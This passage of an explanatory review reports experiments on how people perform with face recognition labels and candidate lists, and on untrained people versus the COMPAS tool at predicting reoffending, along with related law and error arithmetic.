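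Participants did not catch the errors reliably either. Compared with people who judged the same pairs without labels, they were about 15 points less accurate on different-person pairs that the system labeled "same", and 5 points less accurate on same-person pairs that it labeled "different". These figures are rough because they come from only four pairs.

Correct labels helped most on the pairs that people found hardest. The correlation between people's accuracy on a pair without labels and their improvement with a correct label was −0.70. The control group showed the same pattern more weakly (−0.36), probably because of practice and because pairs with unusually low scores tend to score higher the next time. A participant's skill did not predict how much the labels helped.

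Participants in Experiment 1a could have improved on the system's accuracy only slightly. In the threshold model, a person with their average d′ of 1.67 would do best by moving the threshold so far that the label nearly always decided the answer. That person would be right 97.7% of the time, compared with 97.6% for the system alone, assuming that the pairs the system got wrong were no harder for people than the other pairs. The participants' failure to beat the system is therefore unsurprising, and how far they fell below its accuracy is more informative.

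In Experiment 1b, participants also saw a similarity score from 0.00 to 1.00 alongside each label, and they knew that the system answered "same" above 0.50. The researchers gave the two planted errors scores of 0.45 and 0.55, closer to the threshold than any correct answer. Anyone who reversed those two answers and accepted the rest would have got all 84 pairs right. Participants could not have known this, but a score near the threshold is a natural reason to look harder at a pair. They improved from 76.2% to 86.6%, which was not a significantly larger gain than in Experiment 1a.

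### Poor systems and obvious mistakes

Experiment 2a compared a system that was 92.9% accurate with one that was 54.8% accurate, little better than guessing. Participants' accuracy rose from 76.6% to 84.0% with the better system and stayed at about 74% with the poor one.

Experiment 2b tested whether participants had ignored the poor system only because the researchers had told them how bad it was. This time the researchers said only that the system would be right on "most" trials, and the results hardly changed. Participants with the better system went from 74.3% to 81.2%, and those with the poor one from 76.0% to 75.0%. The researchers didn't tell participants after each pair whether they or the system had been right. Carragher and Hancock suggest that people judge a system by the mistakes they can see. The participants had some sense of how good the system was overall, but little sense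 of when it was wrong.

Experiment 3 made the system's mistakes easier to see for one group. Their system erred on the eight pairs that people found easiest, each of which 89% to 99% of earlier participants had judged correctly without help. Another group's system erred on the eight hardest pairs. Both systems were 90.5% accurate. Carragher and Hancock expected the first group to do better than its system, since people would only have to correct obvious errors and accept everything else. If participants had accepted all the correct answers and caught the errors as often as unaided people judged those pairs correctly, they would have scored more than 99%.

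Participants whose system made easy errors scored 82.9%, and those whose system made hard errors scored 83.1%. The gains in sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups. Participants in the easy-error group got about 14 pairs wrong, so they overruled at least six correct answers even if they missed all eight of the system's mistakes. When the system mislabeled the easy pairs, they also judged those pairs less accurately than unaided people had. The evidence that this group did worse than its system is weaker than in the other experiments, partly because the group had only 38 participants. But the result matters more than that of Experiment 1a, because here people could have improved considerably on the system's accuracy.

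A real system's mistakes would probably be harder to catch than these, because people and the Surrey network tended to find the same pairs difficult, though the overlap was far from complete. The correlation between human accuracy and the network's similarity score was 0.56 for same-person pairs and −0.27 for different-person pairs, where a high score is misleading. People may therefore help more in catching impostors than in clearing genuine travellers.

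### Worse than tossing a coin

Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task*, reanalysed the five experiments to see how efficiently people had used the advice. They compared the participants' sensitivity with statistical models of collaboration that ranged from efficient to very inefficient. The participants' sensitivity was closest to that of the least efficient models.

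An ideal partner would weigh each judgment by its reliability. If the system passed on the full strength of its evidence, and its errors were independent of the person's, the best possible sensitivity would be:

d′ together = √(d′ person² + d′ system²)

In Experiment 1a, the participants' unaided d′ was 1.67 and the system's was 3.96, so an ideal team would reach about 4.3. Aided participants reached 2.34. Comparing them with the ideal team is somewhat unfair, because they saw only the system's label and not the strength of the evidence behind it.

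A coin gives a less demanding standard. Imagine someone who tosses a coin for each pair, giving their own unaided answer on heads and the system's on tails. Their expected accuracy is halfway between the two:

| Experiment and system | People alone | People with labels | System alone | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: label only | 75.5% | 83.5% | 97.6% | 86.5% |
| 1b: label and similarity score | 76.2% | 86.6% | 97.6% | 86.9% |
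| 2a: good system, accuracy disclosed | 76.6% | 84.0% | 92.9% | 84.7% |
| 2b: good system, accuracy undisclosed | 74.3% | 81.2% | 92.9% | 83.6% |
| 2a: poor system, accuracy disclosed | 73.9% | 73.6% | 54.8% | 64.4% |
| 2b: poor system, accuracy undisclosed | 76.0% | 75.0% | 54.8% | 65.4% |
| 3: easy errors | 75.3% | 82.9% | 90.5% | 82.9% |
| 3: hard errors | 76.5% | 83.1% | 90.5% | 83.5% |

With the accurate systems, participants did no better than the coin in any of the six groups, and in two groups they did more than two points worse. With the poor system they did far better than the coin, because they mostly kept to their own answers. They relied more on the accurate systems than on the poor one, but still gave their own judgment too much weight when the system was accurate.

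People may rely on a system more when they have to hurry. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, which also used a simulated system, the system's labels improved participants' accuracy most under the tightest time limits. Participants again followed some wrong labels and overruled some correct ones, and they remained less accurate than the system alone even though the researchers had told them its true accuracy.

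### A real network's mistakes

One objection to all of these results is that the errors were artificial. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by showing people the actual answers of FaceNet, a publicly available network. The study used 200 pairs of photographs of men, half from a Glasgow database of White faces and half from a database of Arab faces. FaceNet was 92.9% accurate and made 14 errors, 11 of them on Arab faces.

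In the first experiment, 94 participants, most of them students in Germany, judged four blocks of 48 pairs. One block had no labels. The other three all used FaceNet's labels, but participants were told that the system was 95% accurate in one block and 70% accurate in another, and were given no figure in the third. Labels made participants more accurate when they were told 95% or given no figure. When they were told 70%, the improvement fell just short of statistical significance. Accuracy did not differ significantly among the three blocks with labels, and on average participants were less accurate than FaceNet in all three.

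Participants did much worse on the pairs that FaceNet got wrong, scoring below the average for the block with no labels. The labels probably caused some of this drop, but perhaps not all of it, because pairs that a network gets wrong may also be harder for people. About nine in ten participants were White, so the other-race effect may have made them least accurate on the same Arab faces that FaceNet got wrong most often.

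A later experiment with 75 participants added the network's similarity score, as a percentage, to half of the labels. The scores raised accuracy by only 1.13 points, and only on pairs that FaceNet got right. FaceNet's wrong answers mostly had scores close to the cut-off, so participants could have used the scores to spot possible errors, much as in Carragher and Hancock's Experiment 1b. But the scores made participants more certain of their answers without making them better at catching errors.

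### The forty who beat the network

Although no group was more accurate than FaceNet, some individuals were. In the first experiment, Kokje and colleagues counted how many of the 94 participants exceeded its accuracy in each block:

| What participants saw | Number who exceeded FaceNet's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Labels, accuracy undisclosed | 40 |
| Labels from a system described as 70% accurate | 31 |
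| Labels from a system described as 95% accurate | 30 |
| No labels | 30 |

Most of the 40 people who were more accurate than the network with labels may simply have been good at matching faces, since 30 people exceeded its accuracy with no labels at all. The labels added at most ten people to the count in the best condition and none in the worst, so we can't conclude from the 40 alone that more than two in five people can form a complementary pair with the network.

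Complementarity requires people who see the labels to beat both the network's accuracy and their own unaided accuracy. Someone who got 47 of 48 pairs right alone and 46 with labels could still count among the 40. The counts do not show how many people met both requirements.

Luck matters too, because each block contained only 48 pairs. FaceNet got three wrong in some blocks and four in others, so a participant could beat it by making at most two mistakes in the former or three in the latter. A person whose true accuracy was 90%, which is below FaceNet's, would make at most two mistakes about 13% of the time and at most three about 28% of the time. Some participants would therefore beat FaceNet in one block and lose to it in the next without any change in how well they used its advice.

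A fairer count would include only people who beat both standards again on new faces. None of these studies made such a count, but a follow-up by Carragher and Hancock's team to their own experiments gives some idea of who might qualify. Kokje and colleagues note that participants in the follow-up who equalled or beat the system had already been better than the others at matching faces unaided.

The follow-up was mainly about trust. In it, 160 people in the United States judged 40 pairs of faces without help and 40 with labels from a simulated system that was 95% accurate. Their average accuracy rose from 82.2% without the labels to 91.3% with them, again below the system's. The 130 people who had said beforehand that they trusted the system to help them improved by a median of 10 percentage points, compared with 6.25 for the other 30.

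Trusting the system made people more accurate overall because it was usually right, but it also made them worse at catching its mistakes. Each participant saw two wrong labels in the second half. Those who trusted the system got an average of 1.06 of these two pairs right, compared with 1.33 among those who did not. Without labels, both groups had got about 1.55 of two such pairs right.

Thirty-seven of the 160 participants exceeded the system's 95% accuracy, which meant making no more than one mistake in 40 pairs, and 15 of them got every pair right. Another 37 matched the system at exactly 95%. Eight of these had accepted every label, and another eight had corrected both of the system's errors but overruled two of its correct answers.

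Many participants also seemed to expect that they would reduce the system's accuracy. They knew it was 95% accurate, yet on average they predicted that they would score 81.5% with its help. Only 12 of the 160 expected to score above 95%. The researchers could not tell whether those who predicted lower scores than the system's intended to overrule correct answers or had not thought about what 95% meant.

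### When almost every pair matches

In most of these experiments, half of the pairs showed two different people, whereas impostors are rare at a border. Mueller and colleagues used a more realistic proportion, 10%, and told participants so. Participants tended to answer "same", especially when the system gave only a verdict. This tendency was weaker when they saw a similarity score instead, but the scores did not make them more accurate overall. Aided participants again did not outperform the system.

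Mueller and colleagues did not include an evenly balanced set for comparison. Kokje and colleagues did in another of their experiments. They showed 78 people three blocks of 40 pairs, with different-person pairs making up 50%, 10% or 5%, and did not tell them these proportions. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the blocks, but participants leaned towards answering "same" in the two blocks where different-person pairs were rare.

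Overall accuracy, even when stable, is a poor measure of how well a check stops impostors. In the 5% block, only two of the 40 pairs showed different people. Someone who answered "same" every time would have scored 95% and let both impostors through. FaceNet scored 92.5% on that block because it wrongly rejected two genuine matches and accepted one impostor.

This also makes the count of individuals who beat the network harder to interpret. Thirteen people did so in the balanced block, 26 in the 10% block and 29 in the 5% block. The increase could reflect better use of the advice or a stronger tendency to answer "same". Each block also used different faces, so some sets may have been easier. With so few different-person pairs, one difficult face could change the results considerably.

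Accuracy on different-person pairs is the more useful measure for a border force, and participants were worse on these pairs than on same-person pairs. A convincing experiment would need many more impostors in total while keeping them rare, so each participant would have to judge hundreds or thousands of faces. That would also be closer to an officer's shift than the short online sessions in these studies.

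### No trained examiners or border officers

None of these studies tested forensic facial examiners or serving border officers as a group. No published experiment appears to have tested either group on one-to-one decisions made after seeing an algorithm's answer. Carragher and Hancock called for such a test, and in 2026 Kokje and colleagues still listed it as future work. Researchers have tested professional passport staff with facial recognition software, but on choosing a face from a candidate list rather than one-to-one matching.

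Examiners might do better than the participants in these experiments, since they are more accurate unaided and so may have better grounds for overruling a system. It is less clear that border officers would, because the Sydney passport officers were on average no better than untrained people at matching unfamiliar faces, although some were very accurate. Officers who work daily with a reliable system might learn to stop overruling its correct answers, but the results on trust suggest that they could also come to accept more of its mistakes.

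## How well do operators pick the right face from a list of candidates?

Border gates and the experiments described so far start from two photographs. In a database search, an officer has one photograph and wants to know whether any of the millions on file shows the same person. The software returns a candidate list of the faces it scores as most similar, and an operator decides whether the right one is among them.

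### From one photograph to a list

A search has four steps.

1. An officer submits a photograph, called the probe image, such as a still from a security camera or the picture on a passport application.
2. The software compares the probe with every photograph in the database and gives each one a similarity score.
3. It ranks the photographs by score and displays the top few.
4. A person compares the probe with these candidates, then picks one or rejects them all.

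An operator can make three errors: picking a stranger from a list that does not contain the target, picking a stranger when the target is also on the list, or rejecting a list that contains the target. The target may be missing because they were never in the database or because the software ranked them too low. In many systems, the list is the same length whether or not the target is on it. The system that Italian police use, for example, always returns 50 faces.

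The strangers on the list are also unusually hard to tell from the target, because the software picked them for their resemblance. Suppose an agency sets its threshold so that only one in 100,000 comparisons between different people scores above it. An impostor at a passport gate, which makes one comparison per traveller, would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting through. A search of a million photographs at the same threshold would return about ten strangers, even if the target was not in the database.

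### Passport officers and students

White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, built their test from Australian passport photographs. The passport office searches its files for each applicant's face to find people who already hold a passport under another name. The researchers used the same commercial software as the office to run such searches on a database of more than a million photographs. For each applicant, they kept the eight highest-ranked photographs of other people. In half of the lists, they replaced the lowest-ranked of these with an older photograph of the applicant. They then shuffled the faces so that position gave no clue.

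In the first experiment, 36 students judged 300 lists each and got more than half of them wrong:

| Applicant | Average gap between the two photographs | Lists judged wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Adults aged 40–47 | 9.7 years | 54.9% |
| Adolescents and young adults aged 14–22 | 6.3 years | 58.9% |
| Children aged 6–13 | 6.2 years | 61.0% |

Students did worst with children, even though the children's photographs were taken closer together in time. When the right photograph was on the list, they were less likely to find a child than an adult. This is probably because children's faces change faster as they grow.

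The second experiment compared three groups, who had up to 18 seconds per list. The 48 untrained people, mostly students, were right 47.6% of the time. The 24 passport officers who reviewed such lists as part of their daily work did essentially the same, at 48.1%. They had worked at the office for an average of eight years, but their accuracy was not significantly related to length of service. The seven specialist examiners, who investigate suspected fraud and some of whom give evidence in court, were right 69.1% of the time.

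Half the lists did not contain the target, so someone who rejected every list without looking would have scored 50%, more than the students or the officers. Their lower scores do not rule out skill, since picking at random among the nine possible answers would have scored 11%. But they do mean that both groups picked somebody from lists without the target more often than they found the target in lists with it.

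The examiners did better because they picked the wrong person less often. When the right face was on the list, they rejected the whole list about as often as everyone else did. At the passport office, reviewers check the lists first and pass suspicious cases to examiners. Examiners can correct a reviewer's wrong pick, but they never see a case in which the reviewer overlooked the match and rejected the whole list.

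The size of the examiners' advantage is uncertain, because there were only seven of them and their scores varied widely. A 95% confidence interval for their average score runs from about 54% to 85%. Individual scores among all passport staff, both reviewers and examiners, ranged from 20% to 85%, so White and colleagues recommend choosing staff by testing them on lists like these.

### Estimating errors in real searches

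White and colleagues suggest halving the software's benchmark scores to estimate the accuracy of the whole system. The software they used had put the right person in the top eight in about 90% of searches in an American government test, so the estimate with human review would be about 45%. This estimate is rough because the researchers inserted the older photograph themselves and report no check that the software would have ranked it in the top eight. The software might have missed some of the inserted photographs, and people may find those harder too.

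The proportion of lists containing the target was also unrealistic. The researchers cite one estimate that about 1 in 400 passport applications is fraudulent. One of them reports in *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers* (Route Fifty, 2018) that the average person in the 2015 study picked the wrong face 40% of the time. If reviewers picked a face on 40% of lists without a target, 400 applications would produce about 160 wrong picks and at most one detected fraud. Real reviewers who rarely see a match would probably pick a face far less often, but they would then be likely to miss more frauds.

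The experiment compared groups of people with one another, not with the software choosing alone. It therefore shows that human review is a weak point, but not whether it makes the results better or worse. To test complementarity, researchers would need to compare people's choices with those of a simple automatic rule, such as accepting the top-ranked face if its score exceeds a threshold and rejecting the list otherwise.

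### Longer lists

Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson (2018), in *Humans and algorithms for facial recognition*, tested inexperienced people and experienced reviewers on candidate lists of different lengths. Both groups found the target less often on lists of 100 faces than on shorter ones, even though an agency might request a longer list to avoid missing the target. They also picked the wrong person more often, and were slower and less confident. Correct answers tended to be quick, and people seemed to guess when their search of the list failed.

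A longer list can still be worthwhile if it contains many more of the targets:

share of targets found = share that the software lists × share of those that the person picks

In the American test, the leading algorithms put between 80% and 97% of targets in the top ten. Suppose people find the target in 70% of the ten-face lists that contain it. With the best algorithm, people and software together would find 0.97 × 0.70 = 68% of all targets. A 100-face list that contained every target would do worse if people's success rate on it fell below 68%. With the weakest of the leading algorithms, the longer list would do worse only if that rate fell below 0.80 × 0.70 = 56%. Long lists therefore make most sense with poor software or poor photographs, as long as somebody has time to review them.

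### Better software, closer look-alikes

A larger database also produces closer look-alikes. Participants in White and colleagues' study were slightly more accurate when the applicant was not white (52.3%, against 48.1% for white applicants), the opposite of what the researchers expected. About three-quarters of Australian passport holders are white, so the software had more people to choose from when searching for look-alikes of a white applicant.

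Better software can have the same effect. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment by Clothier and colleagues that compared lists from older and newer algorithms. The newer algorithms returned strangers who were easier to confuse with the target, and examiners using those lists were worse both at finding the target and at rejecting lists without one.

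Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition*, measured how well people notice when commercial software wrongly matches two different people. They ran four algorithms on nearly nine million comparisons between different people and selected some of the highest-scoring pairs. They then showed 801 untrained volunteers 12 pairs each, one at a time, without revealing the algorithm's result. Nine of the 12 pairs showed different people.

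Volunteers wrongly accepted 8.5% of the false matches an algorithm makes at a loose threshold, which passes between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 comparisons of different people. They wrongly accepted 21% of the false matches it makes at a strict threshold, which passes between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. Database searches need strict thresholds because they make so many comparisons, so the second, harder set is closer to what a police reviewer would see.

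Loosening the threshold to make the reviewers' task easier would be a mistake, because more errors would remain even though reviewers would catch a larger share of them. Of a million comparisons between different people, about 1,000 would pass at the loosest of these thresholds and about 10 at 1 in 100,000. If reviewers accepted 8.5% of the first group and 21% of the second, about 85 errors would remain from the first and 2 from the second.

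But the volunteers recognised only 67% of the pairs that showed the same person, counting "not sure" as a rejection. At the strict threshold, they would have removed about four-fifths of the false matches and a third of the true ones. Whether that is an improvement depends partly on how often the target is in the database.

Edakoth and colleagues also found that some algorithms made errors that were easier to spot. At the strict threshold, the volunteers' rate of wrong acceptance varied almost twofold between algorithms of similar accuracy. But each algorithm's rate at that threshold came from only three pairs of faces, so one especially convincing look-alike could account for much of the difference. If the difference is real, an agency could in principle choose software whose mistakes its staff can spot more easily.

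### Scores, order and criminal records

Besides the faces, a reviewer usually sees other information, which may include the software's ranking of the candidates, a score for each, and personal details from the file. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) assigned such information at random to test whether it sways people. They showed 149 online participants a real security-camera image of a suspect, along with three candidates who were all presumably innocent.

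In one task, the candidates had scores of 98, 90 and 84. Participants rated the candidate with the highest score as most similar to the suspect, at 4.21 on a seven-point scale, and the candidate with the lowest score at 3.20. Yet they were almost equally likely to pick any of the three as the culprit. In the other task, one candidate was described as having convictions for similar crimes, one as having been in prison at the time, and one as having served in the Coast Guard. Among participants who picked somebody, 51% chose the candidate with the convictions, about twice the share that chose either of the others.

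A criminal record appeared to influence people's choices more than a score did, but the difference might come from the race of the faces, the kind of information, or both. All the faces in the first task were white and all those in the second were Black, while most participants were white. Each task also used only one suspect.

Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, imitated the Italian police system, which shows a similarity percentage beside each of its 50 candidates. They tested 180 untrained people on ten lists each. Some saw no percentages, some saw them with an explanation, and some saw them but were told to ignore them. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

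The layout of the candidates mattered more. Participants who saw several faces in a grid were right 67% of the time, compared with 57% for those who saw one face per screen and 56% for those who scrolled through a column of four. This conflicts with Stewart and Kukucka's recommendation, drawn from research on witnesses, that reviewers see candidates one at a time so that they do not simply choose the closest. The question remains unsettled because Stewart and Kukucka did not test layouts, and Naser and colleagues did not reproduce the conditions of police work. Their participants memorised the target for five seconds first and had to click to see it again beside a candidate, whereas a police reviewer can keep the probe on the screen.

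The evidence on ranking comes from fingerprint examiners. In a 2012 study that Stewart and Kukucka describe, researchers shuffled the results of real fingerprint searches before examiners saw them. The examiners spent longer on whichever print was at the top and more often declared it a match, whether or not it was. Some fingerprint specialists now want software to hide the scores and shuffle the list. If people reviewing faces behave the same way, some of their apparent confirmation of the software's top candidate is an effect of its position in the list.

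### Arrests after a search

Argueta and colleagues name nine people in the United States whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition search. In all nine cases, a human check failed when a witness wrongly identified the person from a set of photographs, known as a photo line-up.

In the Robert Williams case, the Michigan State Police searched a database of 49 million photographs. The software returned 243 candidates, and an examiner picked Williams, whom it had ranked ninth. His photograph then went into a line-up, and the witness picked him.

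Porcha Woodruff was arrested after a facial recognition search using an image from surveillance video returned an old booking photograph of her. Police put a different picture of her in the line-up, an old driving-licence photograph, although a newer one existed. The victim picked Woodruff. She was eight months pregnant at the time of the crime, but the victim had not mentioned a pregnancy when describing the culprit. The charges were later dismissed.

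These cases show that a trained examiner and a witness can both fail to stop a false match, but not how often this happens. Calculating a rate would require counting all searches, including those in which a reviewer correctly rejected every candidate and those that led to an unrecognised wrongful arrest. The nine cases also cannot be used to compare kinds of review, because Argueta and colleagues chose them as examples of mistaken witnesses.

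A witness is a weak check on a match from a database search. An ordinary line-up places a suspect among five people known to be innocent, and it depends on the suspect having been chosen for some reason other than their face. A database search selects suspects because they look like the culprit, so an innocent suspect may resemble the culprit much more closely than the other five do.

Argueta and colleagues had 104 students learn a man's face by sorting photographs of him from photographs of others, then look for him in a line-up of six. In most line-ups, he was absent, and the top-ranked stranger from a database search took his place:

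| Photographs searched | Students who picked the top-ranked stranger |
|---|---|
| 500 | 8.2% |
| 5,000 | 8.7% |
| 24,000 | 20.2% |

With the largest database, 62.5% of the students picked somebody. If they had chosen evenly among the six faces, about 10% would have picked the stranger, but about twice that share did. The exact increase is uncertain because the largest database came from a different release of the photograph collection and was used in only 104 line-ups. But police databases can be thousands of times larger and should contain even closer look-alikes.

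### What the rules require

A 2026 Indiana law addresses this weakness. If police have used facial recognition to identify a suspect, they may not hold a line-up unless they have other evidence that the suspect committed the crime. The American Psychological Association's guidelines also call for evidence-based grounds for suspicion before anyone appears in a line-up, but Argueta and colleagues note that no federal law requires such grounds.

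Remote biometric identification systems identify people from a distance by searching a database. Under Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, nobody may act on a match from one of these systems unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for police, border, migration and asylum authorities if they consider two checks disproportionate, so the agencies that run many of these searches may not have to comply. The rule does not yet apply. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for this category.

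Technical standards give little guidance on how well people must perform. According to Edakoth and colleagues, the main international standard for biometric testing does not cover human review of matches. The Facial Identification Scientific Working Group's forensic guidelines define the role of a person who reviews candidate lists, but they focus on procedure rather than the combined accuracy of the person and the software. Operators often lack training too. Stewart and Kukucka cite a 2023 US Government Accountability Office report, which found that only 5% of FBI agents using facial recognition had completed formal training in it, and that untrained staff across seven federal agencies had run nearly 60,000 searches.

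### Two reviewers, one list

A two-person rule helps most if the second reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the first's. Take the untrained volunteers' results at the strict threshold, where they accepted 21% of false matches and 67% of true ones. If two such people judged independently and both had to agree:

false matches accepted = 0.21 × 0.21 = 4.4%

true matches accepted = 0.67 × 0.67 = 45%

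The second check would stop most of the remaining false matches, but the two checks together would also reject more than half of the true ones. Specialists should reject fewer true matches.

Two people reviewing the same faces are unlikely to make fully independent errors, even if they never speak, because some look-alikes fool almost everyone, and a second reviewer helps least with those. If half of the false matches each fool 40% of reviewers and the other half each fool 2%, the average is still 21%, but two reviewers would both accept 8% of the false matches, nearly twice as many as in the first calculation.

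The way an agency organises the work can make the overlap worse. If both reviewers see the same ranking, scores and criminal records, this information may push them towards the same face. A second reviewer who knows the first one's answer has a further reason to agree. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* lists knowledge of other experts' decisions among the things that might sway even super-recognisers. Stewart and Kukucka recommend keeping the first reviewer's decision from the second. An agency could also hide the scores and shuffle the list separately for each reviewer.

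Article 14 of the AI Act requires the two checks to be separate, but it does not specify whether the second reviewer may know the first one's answer or must review the whole list. A second reviewer who sees only the probe and the face the first reviewer picked may catch a wrong match, but cannot find a better one elsewhere on the list.

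## Do untrained people predict reoffending as well as a risk tool?

To learn whether a person and a risk tool predict reoffending better together, researchers need to know how well each predicts alone. In the best-known comparison, untrained online workers were about as accurate as COMPAS, the commercial tool described earlier. A replication two years later confirmed the result but also showed how much it depended on the experiment's design.

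### The Broward County data

Both studies drew on records that ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, used in 2016 to test COMPAS for racial bias. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, most people booked into jail in Broward County, Florida, answer a COMPAS questionnaire, and the software turns their answers into scores. A score of 1 to 4 counts as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. ProPublica checked the scores of more than 10,000 defendants against whether they were rearrested over the next two years. Among defendants who were not rearrested, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to have received a higher-risk rating.

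The dataset researchers usually use covers 7,214 defendants from 2013 and 2014. It lists each person's age, sex, race, charge, criminal record and COMPAS scores. Recidivism here means an arrest for a new crime within two years of the scoring, not counting any initial time in jail.

ProPublica's file overrepresents rearrested defendants. Some defendants received their scores too late for a full two-year follow-up, and ProPublica kept those who had been rearrested but left out those who had not. Barenstein (2019) calculated in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* that this error added about 1,000 people to the rearrested group and raised the base rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. He found little effect on overall accuracy or on the false positive and false negative rates. But the error makes any given accuracy look more impressive. COMPAS is right about 65% of the time, while predicting that nobody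 would be rearrested would be right 55% of the time in ProPublica's file and 64% in the corrected one.

In *It's COMPASlicated*, Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021) list further faults. The defendants were awaiting trial when COMPAS scored them, but the two years include arrests made after their cases had closed. Police also patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily than others, so two people who commit the same offence may not be equally likely to be arrested.

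### Four hundred people, fifty defendants each

Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, drew 1,000 defendants at random from the file and divided them into 20 sets of 50. They recruited 400 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant judged one set, so 20 people judged each defendant.

The advertisement was titled "Predicting Crime", according to *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid* (Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2018). Participants earned $1, plus a $5 bonus if they got more than 65% of their answers right. For each defendant, they read a few sentences giving sex, age, the current charge and its seriousness, and the numbers of adult convictions, juvenile felonies and juvenile misdemeanours. They then predicted, yes or no, whether the person would commit another crime within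 two years. After every answer, they saw whether it was right and how accurate they had been so far.

The average participant was right 62.1% of the time, and the median was 64.0%, or 32 of 50 defendants. COMPAS was correct for 65.2% of the defendants, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018).

Individual scores in the same data ranged from 38% to 80% (Bansak 2018, *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?*). The top scores are weak evidence of talent, because if all 400 participants had had the same 62% chance of being right about each defendant, about two would have reached 80% by luck.

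Dressel and Farid also took a majority vote among the 20 people who had judged each defendant. The majority was right 67.0% of the time, which was not significantly different from COMPAS. If the 20 people had made independent errors, the majority would have been right about 86% of the time. It was actually only five percentage points more accurate than a single participant, so the participants must often have misjudged the same defendants, as one would expect given that they had all read the same few facts.

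The claim that untrained people match COMPAS therefore depends mainly on combining the votes of 20 people, which courts do not do for each defendant. Holsinger and colleagues point out that the average individual was less accurate than COMPAS by a small but statistically significant margin.

### Error rates by race

The descriptions did not mention race, yet the majority votes produced much the same racial gap as COMPAS. The AI Incident Database reproduces a press report with the figures:

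| Error rate | Majority of 20 people | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| False positives, Black defendants | 37.1% | 40.4% |
| False positives, White defendants | 27.2% | 25.4% |
| False negatives, Black defendants | 29.2% | 30.9% |
| False negatives, White defendants | 40.3% | 47.9% |

A second wave of participants read the same descriptions with the defendant's race added. This made almost no difference to overall performance. The majority's accuracy was 66.5%, compared with 67.0% without race, and the AUC, calculated from the share of the 20 people who answered yes, was 0.709 in both waves.

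Part of the gap follows from arithmetic, as Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016) shows. Suppose that 60% of high-scoring defendants and 30% of low-scoring ones are rearrested, whatever their race. Of 100 people in each of two groups, 60 have high scores in the first and 30 in the second. In the first group, 52 people are not rearrested, and 24 of them had high scores, a false positive rate of 46%. In the second, 61 are not rearrested, and 12 of them had high scores, a rate of 20%. A high score carries the same chance of rearrest in both groups, but people who are not rearrested are more than twice as likely to have one in the first group. Any forecaster who relies on criminal records, human or machine, will tend to produce such a gap where rearrest rates differ. The calculation does not show whether the gap is fair, and the rearrest rates may themselves reflect heavier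 policing of Black neighbourhoods.

### Two facts about a defendant

Dressel and Farid also tested how little information a model needs to match COMPAS, which draws on 137 pieces of information about each person. They found that two were enough: age and the number of previous convictions. A logistic regression, a standard statistical method, combines them like this:

chance of rearrest = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × age + c × convictions))

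The computer estimates the weights a, b and c from past cases. The chance of rearrest falls with age and rises with each conviction, and the model predicts a rearrest when that chance exceeds 50%. It was about 65% accurate, the same as COMPAS.

The contrast between 137 facts and two is less striking than it sounds because, as Holsinger and colleagues note, relatively little of the information COMPAS collects about changeable circumstances, such as a person's job or drug use, counts towards the risk score. They argue that this information is useful because probation officers can use it to decide what help a person needs.

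The result helps explain why untrained people did so well. Every description included the two most useful facts, with only a handful of others to distract from them. The result also suggests that COMPAS is not a demanding benchmark. *From Arraignment to Resolution* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which simple models, some short enough to fit on one page, outperformed COMPAS on pretrial data from Florida and Kentucky. The study also found that models built for one place often predict poorly in another, so a local model has an advantage over a tool sold nationwide.

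### Votes as probabilities

A judge may need to know whether a defendant's chance of rearrest is 20% or 45%, and a yes-or-no forecast treats these as the same. Bansak therefore took the share of the 20 people who had answered yes as an estimate of the defendant's chance of rearrest. He scored these estimates with the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

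The outcome is 1 for a rearrest and 0 otherwise, and lower scores are better. Giving every defendant a 50% chance of rearrest would score 0.25. The participants' votes scored 0.240, which is barely better. Two statistical models using the same facts did significantly better than the participants.

The votes were too extreme when treated as probabilities. If 19 of 20 people answer yes, the estimate is 95%, but they may all be responding to the same long criminal record, and the true chance may be far lower. Bansak's analysis shows that two methods with similar accuracy can differ in how useful their estimates would be to a court. It does not overturn Dressel and Farid's accuracy figures, because they never claimed that the votes were probabilities.

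### Four datasets

Holsinger and colleagues, several of whom had spent their careers developing and studying risk tools, argued that the experiment gave untrained people an advantage because it showed them only relevant facts and trained them through feedback. They also doubted that all the participants were untrained, since a task called "Predicting Crime" might attract people who knew the subject, and Dressel and Farid had not asked whether participants had such knowledge.

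Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, tested the effects of feedback and information directly. They recruited 645 people on Mechanical Turk, again for a study about predicting criminal behaviour, so their experiment does not answer the doubt about who takes part. Each participant judged 50 people from one of four datasets:

| Dataset | Cases | Outcome | Base rate |
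|---|---|---|---|
| Broward County, any crime | 1,000 | Rearrest | 48% |
| Broward County, violent crime | 1,000 | Rearrest for a violent crime | 11% |
| Midwestern state, correctional supervision | 311 | Rearrest | 29% |
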